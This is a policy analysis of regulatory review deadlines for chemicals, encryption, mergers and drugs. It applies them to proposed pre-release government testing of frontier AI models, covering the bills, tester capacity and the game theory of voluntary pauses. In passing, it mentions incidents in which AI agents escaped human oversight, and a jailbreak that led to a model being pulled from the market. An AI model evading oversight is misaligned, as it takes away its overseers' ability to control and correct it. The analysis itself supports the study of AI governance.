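GAO put more weight on EPA's failure to plan its hiring. EPA replied that the main problem was money, since Congress had given it far more work without a matching budget. Both explanations have some merit, but EPA's budget requests for the programme stayed roughly level from 2016 to 2022, so Congress wasn't solely responsible. Fees brought in little extra. The law lets EPA recover up to 25% of its costs from chemical companies, but under the first fee rule it recovered only about 13% of a cost estimate that it called artificially low.

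Requiring a positive finding doesn't always make reviews late. The same law and 90-day deadline apply to new genetically modified microbes, and EPA finished 62% to 97% of those reviews on time in each year GAO examined. EPA receives at most a few dozen of these notices a year, and they are rarely contentious. It allowed 158 of 159 microbes onto the market without restrictions. For ordinary chemicals, it imposed restrictions or required more tests before allowing them onto the market in 668 of 1,201 cases. Each of those cases needs a legal order, which the company usually has to sign.

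#### The current backlog

On 1 November 2025, EPA had 583 cases under review: 446 full notices and 137 applications for exemptions, mostly for chemicals made in small amounts. For 144 of the full notices, the agency was waiting for companies to send information or sign an order. The total has changed little since then. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, puts it at 584 in January 2026 and 571 on 1 June.

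Most of the full notices are well past 90 days. At the end of May, 416 of 453 were late and 307 had been waiting for more than a year, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) from the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main lobby group.

In fiscal year 2025, EPA received 175 valid notices and closed 148, including 20 that companies withdrew. By the queueing result applied to China's filings, 446 open cases and 148 completions a year imply an average of about three years per notice. This estimate is rough because the backlog isn't steady, but it is consistent with the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's description of the average review time as multiple years. EPA both received and decided 18 notices in fiscal year 2025, taking less than six months on average. The firm finds this encouraging, but counting only notices received and decided in the same year excludes any review that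 took longer than a year, which biases the average downward.

EPA also has a 30-day deadline for reviewing exemption applications for chemicals that a company makes in amounts of no more than 10,000 kilograms a year. EPA has acknowledged that it built up a backlog of these applications over four years, and Beveridge & Diamond report that it was still overrunning the deadline in 2026. With 137 applications open and 248 completed in fiscal year 2025, the average wait is probably six or seven months. That is shorter than the wait for a full notice, but EPA overruns both deadlines by a large factor.

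A late review does not always delay a sale. Since the law changed, companies have sent EPA about 2,800 valid notices and reported starting production of about 1,480 new chemicals. Some of the others are still under review, and companies may have dropped some for commercial reasons or because of the wait. Industry representatives told GAO that the delays keep safer substitutes for older chemicals off the market. An environmental group responded that companies could speed up reviews by sending complete information at the start, and that speed is the wrong measure for a law meant to prevent harm.

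### Encryption exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, reviews encryption products because foreign armies and spies can use them too. For the more sensitive ones, a company sends BIS a "classification request" with the product's technical details. A coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, also reviews the request. Under BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the company may export the product after 30 days unless BIS has told it that the product doesn't qualify.

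BIS can stop the 30-day clock by placing the request on "hold without action" if it needs more information, or for any other reason necessary to classify the product accurately. If 30 days pass without a reply from BIS, the company can start selling abroad, but BIS can still ask questions. If the company doesn't answer within 14 days, or 28 with an extension, BIS can suspend or revoke its permission to export.

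Even so, the 30-day wait rarely blocks a sale. The rule applies only to exports, so a company can sell the product in the United States on the first day. Most products also no longer need a request. A rule in the Federal Register (2010) ended the 30-day wait for most mass-market encryption products, so companies could export them as soon as they had registered and promised an annual report. According to Jones Day's *Commerce Reduces Requirements Relating to Mass-Market Encryption Items and Publicly Available Software* (2021), BIS later dropped the annual report for most of these products.

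The products that still need a request include high-capacity network equipment, code-breaking tools and software for breaking into networks, as BIS's *License Exception ENC* explains. But a company can export most of these to a list of friendly countries, including Japan, Australia and most of Europe, as soon as it submits the request. If an American company submits a request for a powerful new router on 1 March, it can sell the router in Texas and Germany that same day and to a private phone company in Brazil from 31 March. It needs a licence to sell to the Brazilian army.

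Patches, upgrades and new releases don't require a new request either, unless they change the encryption itself or another feature that affects the product's export status.

Figures on how often BIS stops the clock are hard to find. The best comparison is with export licences, which need a positive decision. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, within its 90-day benchmark. A 43-day government shutdown contributed to that average, but the 2024 average was almost as high, at 60 days. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump* reports that in an earlier year BIS handled 41,446 applications in an average of 26 days. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* cites an April 2026 survey in which exporters complained of growing delays, and testimony by the head of BIS that the bureau was examining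 licences more closely. Closer examination makes exporters wait longer for a licence, but a company that has submitted a classification request can export after 30 days unless BIS stops the clock.

### Encryption modules for government use

Another part of the Commerce Department, the standards institute NIST, runs a much slower review of encryption jointly with the Canadian government. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive but unclassified information must use a validated "module", meaning the chip or software that does the encrypting. Vendors can sell unvalidated modules to anyone else, so validation is a condition of government purchase, not premarket approval.

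The vendor first pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module against a standard called FIPS 140-3. The laboratory sends its report to the programme, where government reviewers check it and send back questions. If they are satisfied, they issue a certificate that normally lasts five years. No law sets a deadline for them, and a module is never approved automatically because they haven't responded.

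In recent years vendors and laboratories have commonly reported waits of more than a year after the laboratory submits its report. Much of that time passes before a reviewer opens the file. The move from the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, made the queue worse because vendors rushed to submit modules before the cut-off and later needed new certificates under the new rules. In 2024 the programme began issuing interim certificates, which take less checking and last only two years. Interim certificates clear the queue faster, but vendors have to come back sooner.

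Vendors keep changing their software while they wait for a certificate. Each certificate covers a specific version of a module, so a version that fixes a flaw isn't automatically covered. A government agency may then have to choose between a validated version with a known weakness and a repaired version it isn't supposed to use.

The gap was 19 months for OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the internet relies on. Its developers released version 3.1.2 in August 2023. The module in that version got its FIPS 140-3 certificate in March 2025, the same month the developers stopped supporting the 3.1 series. The delay did less harm than it could have because OpenSSL keeps its validated code in a separate component that newer versions can load. Government users could therefore update most of the library, but not the validated component itself.

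The government has partly recognised the problem. The validation programme has a quicker route for fixes to publicly listed vulnerabilities. In January 2025 FedRAMP, which vets cloud services for federal agencies, issued a policy that gives providers more freedom to run patched versions of validated modules.

A routine software patch needs no new request to BIS but may need a new certificate from NIST, even though the two agencies are in the same department and often deal with the same software. The requirements differ because BIS reviews how powerful a product's encryption is, which a patch seldom changes, while NIST checks whether the encryption works correctly, and even a small change to the code can break it.

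### Mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then wait 30 days before completing it. In 2025, this requirement applied to most deals worth more than $126.4 million. The review is legal and involves no product testing. Officials read the companies' documents and talk to customers and competitors to judge whether the merger would reduce competition.

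Thirty days is usually too short to settle that question in a difficult case, but the agencies only need to decide by then whether to investigate further. If they do nothing, the companies may complete the deal. The agencies can also end the wait early if the companies ask. They suspended this "early termination" in February 2021, citing a surge in filings and the change of administration, and brought it back four years later. In the meantime, even harmless mergers generally had to wait the full 30 days, but no longer than that.

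If officials are worried about a merger, they send a "second request" for documents and data before the 30 days end. The waiting period then continues until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. Complying usually takes months because the companies may have to hand over millions of pages. Companies often agree to give the agency another two or three months after that. The law firm Dechert, which tracks major merger investigations, has reported that they last about a year on average.

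In the year to September 2022, companies reported 3,152 transactions, and the agencies issued second requests for only 47, or about 1.5%. If those took a year each and all the others took 30 days, the average would be 35 days, which would greatly understate the wait for deals that receive a second request.

A buyer can also give officials more time by withdrawing its notice and filing again, which starts a new 30-day period. It may do so because waiting another month costs much less than complying with a second request. This resembles the voluntary suspensions at EPA, except that the merger agencies still face a fixed deadline at the end of the second 30 days.

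The antitrust agencies can still sue years after a review deadline passes, though by then a merger is hard to undo. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued to reverse the purchase in 2020 and lost in 2025. In August 2021, citing a "tidal wave" of filings, the FTC began sending some companies letters warning that it was still investigating their mergers and that they would complete them at their own risk.

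The 30 days often add no delay, because the companies need at least that long anyway to arrange finance, hold shareholder votes and get approval from other countries.

### Why some deadlines hold

| Review | Written period | If the government is silent at the end | Cases that get a full review | How the clock stops | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | 90 days | The company keeps waiting | All full notices | The company agrees to a suspension | More than 180 days |
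| Encryption exports | 30 days | The company may export | Only listed types of product | BIS places a hold | None at home and usually none for friendly countries; 30 days for many other buyers |
| Encryption modules | None | The vendor keeps waiting | Most new modules and major changes | There is no clock | Often more than a year |
| Mergers | 30 days | The companies may complete the deal | About 1.5% | The agency issues a second request | 30 days, or about a year after a second request |

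The two reviews that let applicants proceed if the agency hasn't responded by the deadline are also the two that usually finish on time. That is partly true by definition, since a period that ends automatically can't overrun. When an agency with such a deadline has too much work, it examines some cases less thoroughly instead of making applicants wait. The FTC's warning letters are evidence of this, because the agency was letting deals proceed that it hadn't finished investigating. Before 2016, EPA similarly let four-fifths of new chemicals through without a formal finding on their risks. An automatic deadline therefore gives companies certainty about timing, but the public can't assume that a product has been thoroughly checked once the deadline passes.

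EPA's experience after 2016 is the closest thing here to an experiment, because the agency and the 90-day deadline stayed the same. However, Congress changed the default and the amount of work at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The microbe reviews suggest that the amount of work matters a great deal, since EPA mostly meets its deadline for them even though it must make a positive finding. Drug reviews suggest the same. Silence from the FDA never lets a company sell a drug, but the agency usually meets its goals because company fees pay for thousands of staff and the goals allow many months.

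Selecting a few cases for full review can save even more time than hiring. Suppose a quick check takes a reviewer one day and a full review takes 20. An agency that fully reviews 100 cases needs 2,000 working days. If it checks all 100 quickly and fully reviews the 20 most worrying, as EPA roughly did before 2016, it needs 500. If it fully reviews only two, which is close to the share of mergers that receive a second request, it needs 140. These figures are invented, but they show why the merger agencies can handle thousands of notices a year on a 30-day deadline. However, a quick check can miss something. It works reasonably well for mergers because a company's market share is a useful early warning, but it would work less well for a chemical with little data.

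Every agency with a written deadline can extend it, but agencies seem to do so less often when it takes more work. A second request occupies the merger agencies' own lawyers and economists for months, so they use it sparingly. EPA can extend a chemical review by up to 90 days for good cause, but it must publish its reasons, and a company can challenge them in court. It can instead ask the company for a suspension, without having to publish reasons or face a court challenge to them. According to GAO, EPA had used the formal extension only once since 2016, during a government shutdown, and relied on suspensions for nearly all its other late reviews.

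## How well do these delays predict delays for AI?

Reviews in other sectors are a poor guide to how long an AI review would take, but a better guide to what would make it run late. The FDA takes a median of 12 months to approve a standard new drug. An AI company would release six or seven flagship models in that time, at the recent median of 56 days between releases.

### The sectors side by side

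| Product | Written period | Actual review time | Time to produce the evidence | Time until a successor or rival arrives | Review as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard new drug | 12 months from submission | 12 months | About 7 years of human trials | About 13 years | 8% |
| High-risk device | 180 days | 320 days | For stents, about 9 months more than in Europe | 3 to 4 years | 23–31% |
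| Airliner (737 MAX 8) | None | 14 months from first flight | 4 years from application to first flight | 19 years | 6% |
| New chemical | 90 days | Usually over 180 days | No good figure | Often decades | Small |
| Encryption module (OpenSSL 3.1.2) | None | 19 months from release to certificate | Mostly within the 19 months | 19 months | 100% |
| Flagship AI model in the US | Up to 30 days | About six weeks for GPT-5.6 | Several weeks | 56 days | 54% for 30 days, 75% for six weeks |

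The last two columns are rough because products lose their market in different ways. The drug figure, 13 years, is about how long a typical product is sold before generic copies arrive. The device figure comes from Stern's estimate that a pioneer's extra 7.2 months took up 16 to 21% of its time without a rival, which implies a total of 34 to 45 months. The airliner figure is the time between the certification of the 737-800 in 1998 and the certification of the MAX 8. The OpenSSL figure measures the time until the end of support for that series. China's AI filings aren't in the table because one filing seems to cover a chatbot's later versions.

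These figures are no use for forecasting how long an AI review would take, because the two obvious ways of applying them give very different results. An AI review would take a year if it lasted as long as the FDA's, but only about four days if it took up the same share of the product's life, 8%.

The encryption module is probably the closest match to an AI model, since it is also software that its makers replace often. Its certificate arrived in the month that support ended, which is worrying. But this is a single case, and the delay held up only government buyers.

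### Why an AI review could be faster

Drug trials take years because researchers have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them, whereas a tester can run a thousand copies of an AI model at once. The longest pre-release tests METR lists took three weeks, and one person could check the question sets in China's national standard by hand in about the same time.

Repairs are also quicker for AI models. Anthropic and the government settled the Fable 5 dispute in 18 days, while Boeing's MAX 7 got its certificate 30 months after the company gave up seeking an exemption for its anti-ice system.

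AI review would also have very few applicants. The FDA received 4,151 submissions for ordinary devices in a year, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. It suggests that with so few labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

Some AI tests need human participants and take time. To find out whether a model helps amateurs do dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to watch amateurs do laboratory work, and more computing power doesn't speed up steps such as growing cells. A government centre that runs its own tests also does work that the FDA leaves to drug companies, so its review includes some of the time listed in the evidence column. Even so, the total should be weeks or months rather than years.

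### Why it could be slower

Nobody has settled what an AI model must do to pass a pre-release review. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article "The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate" argues that the necessary tests don't exist yet and that testers can't say when they have tested a system enough to call it safe. It adds that researchers will have to rebuild the science as models cross new thresholds.

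The same uncertainty seems to explain why, in Stern's data, the first high-risk device of a kind waited 34% longer than later ones. A frontier model that can do something no earlier model could is like the first device of a kind, and the next model may be too. Reviews of frontier models might therefore never become routine.

The harms of AI are also harder to define. Drug researchers can count deaths in a trial, but an AI tester usually measures an ability, such as finding software flaws. Someone then has to judge how much damage people could do with that ability and how much the safeguards would prevent. Anthropic considered the Fable 5 jailbreak minor, while the government took the model off the market over it. Under a premarket review, a disagreement like that would lead to rounds of questions, which stop the review clock for medical devices.

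Regulators would also have to decide which changes to a model need a new review. The FRONTIER Act, one of three bills now before Congress, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That threshold is ten times the European one, and it counts both the original training and any later "substantial modification". Once a model exceeds the threshold, it stays above it however small the next change is, so the threshold can't distinguish a bug fix from a dangerous new version.

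### How much testing can the government do?

The American testing centre, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. The government hired a director for CAISSI in April and fired the appointee within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in since.

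The FDA's drug fees alone are about 146 times the centre's budget. Together, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been releasing about 17 flagship models a year. If the centre spent its whole budget testing those, it would have about $590,000 for each, which might pay for two specialists for a year and leave little for computing.

The budget understates the government's capacity, since the NSA and other agencies also take part and developers have sent engineers to help. A better clue is the centre's output of about 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026. That is nearly two a month, close to the rate of the hypothetical office in the earlier queueing examples. But some of the models were already public, and a quick check of a released model may take far less work than a full review of a new one.

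The centre may get more money. The draft bill summarised in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, June 2026) would authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. New staff would also take time to become useful, as EPA found when it tried to rebuild its team of health assessors.

Using private testers would not remove the shortage soon. According to the Examiner article, small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do the strongest independent work, with whatever access they can negotiate. Demand for them is about to rise. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers all approach the same few groups, the waits could lengthen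 before any new law takes effect.

### The argument over approval

Proposals for government approval of AI models predate the current bills. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before federal policy turned against regulation for fear of discouraging development. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers above a computing threshold submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

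Supporters of compulsory review mostly argue that voluntary schemes reach only as far as companies allow. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and many other groups made this case to the Senate in September. They asked for binding government standards and independent audits, citing incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight. Their letter calls for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", but doesn't estimate how long that would take. Requiring review before internal use as well could reduce the rate of releases in addition to delaying each one.

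Opponents of licensing often cite nuclear power. NuScale, an American reactor company, applied for approval of a small reactor at the end of 2016, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its safety review 44 months later. NuScale reported spending more than $500 million preparing the application. This is good evidence that approval can be slow and expensive, but weaker evidence that it added delay, because the first plant was not due to start running until 2029. NuScale and its customer cancelled the plant in 2023 after the expected cost of its power rose sharply.

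A more general worry is that regulators have a reason to ask for one more test, because officials get blamed for approving a dangerous product, while few people notice when a good one arrives late. The FDA's history suggests that deadlines and funding can offset this pressure, since its reviews became much faster after 1992 even though Congress kept the requirement to prove that drugs work.

Some people propose private verifiers as an alternative to both a slow regulator and no regulator. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He wants private verifiers to compete in a market and be accountable for real-world outcomes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects such verifiers to compete on speed because no developer wants to hire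 one known to be slow. They would still have to be rigorous, since the Commerce Department could revoke their licences for shoddy work.

Competition would probably make reviews faster. But a developer may also prefer a verifier who asks fewer questions, and the government can revoke a lax verifier's licence only after it notices the problem. Europe's private device certifiers let stents onto the market sooner than the FDA did, but with far less evidence that they worked. On the 737 MAX, where the FAA relied on Boeing employees, the agency's engineers missed a major software change. Neither case is quite the same as a licensed verifier that serves several companies, and such a verifier would still have other customers if one threatened to leave.

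### Three bills in Congress

None of the three main bills is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
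| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| Before release | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| If the government does nothing | The developer waits | The developer can probably release | Probably release, once the tests are done |

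The last row is an inference from how each system works. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime that in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. Their comparison gives no decision deadline for any of the bills. For the MONITOR Act, the deadline is the most important number, because a model stays unreleased if the government doesn't respond.

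The FRONTIER Act is the least likely of the three to delay an ordinary release. In the version introduced in July, private verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to the government at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Examiner article. A routine release would then face little or no delay, while a disputed one would have to wait for the court's decision. That version also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend a model, even for use inside the company, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. If the office has as little legal footing as the title suggests, it may struggle to hire the people it needs.

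The SAFE AI Act could affect the pace of AI the most. Its evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let the regulator require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Any slowdown from those limits would be deliberate, so counting it as a delay caused by slow review would be misleading.

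Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. A company that released a flagship model every 56 days would release nine or ten in that time. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. But a regulator that started tomorrow would have only a $10 million testing centre to rely on, and it could use the 18 months to hire staff and write the tests.

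### Low and high cases for three designs

The added-delay formula can illustrate how these designs might compare, but the results are not forecasts because most of the inputs are assumptions. As before, R is the review time, F is the repair time and P is the developer's remaining preparation time.

In every low case, the developer submits the model 45 days before finishing its own work, and the testers find nothing to fix. In every high case, the developer submits it only 14 days before finishing, and the testers find a flaw that takes 18 days to repair, about as long as the Fable 5 dispute lasted. Repairs begin when the review ends, and the testers don't review the model again.

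In the low case, the 30-day and 90-day reviews take the full time allowed, since FDA reviewers tend to work to the deadline. In the high case, the clock also stops for 13 days, so the 30-day review takes 43 days. That is close to the time between when OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 for officials and when it released the model to the public.

Estimating the delay from prior approval requires figures from other sources. The low case uses 60 days, the average that Beijing reported for its AI filings. The high case uses 150 days, the average time a model would spend at an office that receives 1.8 models a month and can test two.

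| Design | Case | R | F | P | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary 30 days | Low | 30 | 0 | 45 | 0 days |
| Voluntary 30 days | High | 43 | 18 | 14 | 47 days |
| 90 days, as in the draft order | Low | 90 | 0 | 45 | 45 days |
| 90 days, as in the draft order | High | 103 | 18 | 14 | 107 days |
| Prior approval | Low | 60 | 0 | 45 | 15 days |
| Prior approval | High | 150 | 18 | 14 | 154 days |

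These delays run to the first release outside the company. If trusted partners get the model first, the public waits longer.

In the low cases, prior approval adds less delay than a 90-day review only because the table assumes that the approving regulator decides in 60 days and the 90-day reviewer uses all its time. A regulator with plenty of staff and a clear test can require approval without holding models up for long. The legal form matters more when reviewers fall behind, because a company waiting for approval can't release the model until they decide. If the repaired model in the high case had to rejoin the same queue, the delay would rise from 154 days to 304, long enough for more than five flagship releases at the recent pace.

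Under the 90-day design, developers would find it hard to avoid delay by submitting models earlier. They would have to submit each model with 90 days of preparation left. That is longer than the usual gap between flagship releases, so testers would often receive a model before its predecessor had come out. The model would also be quite unfinished, and testers might need to test it again.

The SAFE AI Act doesn't fit neatly into the table. Evaluators inside a company could start work during training, as the FAA does with aircraft, which should shorten R. But if staff couldn't use a finished model until the tests ended, the company could do little preparation during the tests. If the evaluators needed ten days after training and the company couldn't start on its next model until they finished, the release cycle would grow from 56 days to 66, and the company would release about 15% fewer models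 a year. Since companies already work on several models at once, a ten-day wait would probably have a smaller effect than this.

GPT-5.6 offers a rough check on the table's range of 0 to 47 days for the voluntary design. On the day of the limited preview, Altman posted that the model was launching that way at the government's request "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Altman had a reason to blame the government for an unpopular decision, but if open access was the plan, the added delay was close to the full 13 days, well within the range.

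The voluntary high case also assumes that the developer stays until the review ends. A developer could instead release the model on day 30, with the testers' questions unanswered and the flaw still in it, which would cut the added delay from 47 days to 16. OpenAI didn't leave early in June, but it had less to lose by waiting because its main rival's best model was off the market.

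## Would competition erode a voluntary pause?

Companies kept several voluntary pauses (halts or waits that no law requires) in 2026, although many people expect such a pause to collapse as soon as one company suspects that another will break it and use the time to win customers. Most of these pauses were short, however, and most stopped training or internal work rather than the sale of a finished model.

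### A game between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model and can either release it now or wait 30 days for more testing. The invented scores below show how much each company likes each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two competing developers both wait, neither loses customers to the other, and both sell safer models. If only one waits, the other takes some of its customers. If both release right away, neither gains customers from the other, but both sell riskier models.

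A scores higher by releasing, whether B waits (4 instead of 3) or releases (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both release and score 1, even though each would have scored 3 if both had waited.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a rule for when a company in this position should cooperate. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will wait. A should wait if:

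3p + 0(1 − p) > 4p + 1(1 − p)

The left side is 3p and the right side is 3p + 1, so A should never wait, even if it is certain that B will. Building trust between the companies therefore achieves nothing unless the scores also change.

The scores also assume that companies benefit from being first, though Askell and colleagues accept that they may not. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if that advantage is large enough, there is no dilemma to solve.

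### What could make waiting pay

Suppose the risk of lawsuits lowers a company's score for releasing early by two points. A company that releases early then scores 2 if the other waits and −1 if the other also releases early, while a company that waits still scores 3 or 0. Each company now does better by waiting, whatever the other does. With these numbers, any penalty above one point would have this effect.

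Liability may not deter AI harms very strongly. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so it has little reason to worry about the part it couldn't pay. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are also too diffuse to trace to one developer. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says he wants Congress to keep existing liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

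Customers who value testing can punish an early release only if another company offers a tested model. If the two-point penalty therefore applies only to a company that releases while the other waits, A should wait when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to wait. A's choice then depends heavily on whether it trusts B, so a public promise from B could change what A does. This argument is weakened by the fact that most customers can't judge how safe a model is, just as they can't judge the safety of aviation software.

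A credible threat of government action has the same effect as a fine. Ball and Frazier gave it as one reason to expect companies to accept voluntary testing, and the suspension of Fable 5 made the threat much more believable. But such a threat only protects a pause that the government wants, so it would do little for a company that wished to wait longer than officials had asked.

#### Repeated play

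The companies also meet again with every new model, so a company that breaks a pause today may find that nobody waits next time. Suppose that each company waits until the other breaks the pause, and never waits again after that. Let w be how much the next release matters compared with this one. A company that keeps waiting scores 3 every time, while one that breaks the pause scores 4 once and 1 from then on. Waiting is better if:

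3/(1 − w) > 4 + w/(1 − w)

This simplifies to w > 1/3, which means the next release must matter more than a third as much as this one. That seems easy to satisfy when flagship models come out every couple of months.

Hidden cheating can spoil this, because a company can retaliate only if it knows the other has cheated. Everyone can see a public release, but outsiders can't easily see whether a company has cut its testing short or put a new model to work on its own research. If the cheating stays hidden for one extra round, the cheating company scores 4 twice, and w has to exceed 0.58 instead of 0.33 for the pause to hold.

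A pause could also fail if the prize for releasing alone is so large that later rounds hardly matter. If releasing alone scored 10 instead of 4, w would have to exceed 0.78 for the pause to hold. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could make the contest more like a game that the companies play only once. Fast progress is also the main reason people give for wanting a pause, so the conditions that motivate a pause could also make it harder to sustain.

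### More companies and a closer race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

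The danger depends on the number of teams, n, and on "enmity", e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. It also depends on μ, the range over which capability varies. When μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting safety gains little. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, then:

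chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

(The chance is zero if μ is at least as large as en.) There is a separate formula for the case in which every team knows every team's capability. With μ set to 1, the two formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows capabilities | Disaster if everybody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
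| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, as one would expect, but, more surprisingly, so does more information. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. It can be careful if it knows it is far ahead, but it cuts safety to stay in front if it knows its rival is close behind. AI companies publish benchmark scores with every release, so their situation is much nearer to the last column than to the one before it.

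This need not conflict with the repeated game, where seeing more of what a rival does helped, because the two involve different kinds of information. A pause is easier to keep if companies can check each other's safety work, but harder if they can see exactly how close the race is. An outside inspector would help by confirming that a company had waited, without revealing how good its model was.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has a single finish line and its teams can't punish each other or strike a deal. AI companies have so far raced to stay ahead from one release to the next, which gives them more chances to cooperate than the model's teams have. The model's prediction that a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead is more useful, because there is some evidence on how large AI companies' leads are.

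### What is a month worth?

In November, Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If a few months means three, six weeks is nearly half the lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have together released about 1.4 flagships a month, so a company that waits 30 days should expect about one rival flagship to appear in the meantime.

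Anthropic's revenue allows a rough estimate of what a delay would cost. Its securities filing of 2 November 2026 reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month. Delaying one model by a month would cost far less than that, because customers would keep paying for the models they already use. The company would mainly risk slower growth. Revenue rose about 47% from the previous quarter, or roughly 14% ($0.7 billion) a month.

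| Assumption about a 30-day delay | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| The model would have brought in half of a month's growth, and revenue catches up within a month of release | About $0.35 billion |
| The model would have brought in all of that growth, and revenue catches up as quickly | About $0.7 billion |
| As above, and customers worth 2% of revenue also leave for a year | About $2 billion |
| Every later model slips as well, so revenue runs a month behind for a year | Over $8 billion |

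At that quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so the first three cases cost between 0.5% and 3% of annual revenue. The share of growth that depends on new models is a guess. If a shortage of computers limits how many customers the company can serve, a new model adds less revenue, so a delay costs less. A company might fear the last case if it expected all its models to face the same wait and its rivals' models to face none.

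Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for voluntary testing, thinks even short delays are serious. In a June essay quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that a developer earns back much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay" therefore shortens this period. If it lasts four months, a 30-day delay takes up a quarter of it.

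That holds if the window closes on a fixed date, as it does when rivals carry on as planned. If all the leading companies wait 30 days, the window both opens and closes later, and each company loses much less. Ball's point is therefore a strong argument against making one company wait alone, but a weaker one against a rule for everyone.

Even if every American developer waited, Chinese developers would gain time to catch up. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the American leaders by some months. If the gap were six months, one 30-day wait would use up a sixth of it. Later waits wouldn't each use up another sixth, provided that companies kept working on the next model during the wait. Customers could switch to an open model, but it would be weaker than the American one they already had. Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important ingredient for frontier models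 and that democracies have a substantial lead over China in it, which a short wait would leave intact.

### How the companies' promises changed

A company that delays a release on its own can suffer commercially. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that this decision had real commercial consequences. ChatGPT became the product that most people associated with AI.

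In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It weakened that promise over the next two and a half years. Under a 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. According to Time magazine, it would now consider delaying development if it was ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that stopping made little sense while competitors carried on.

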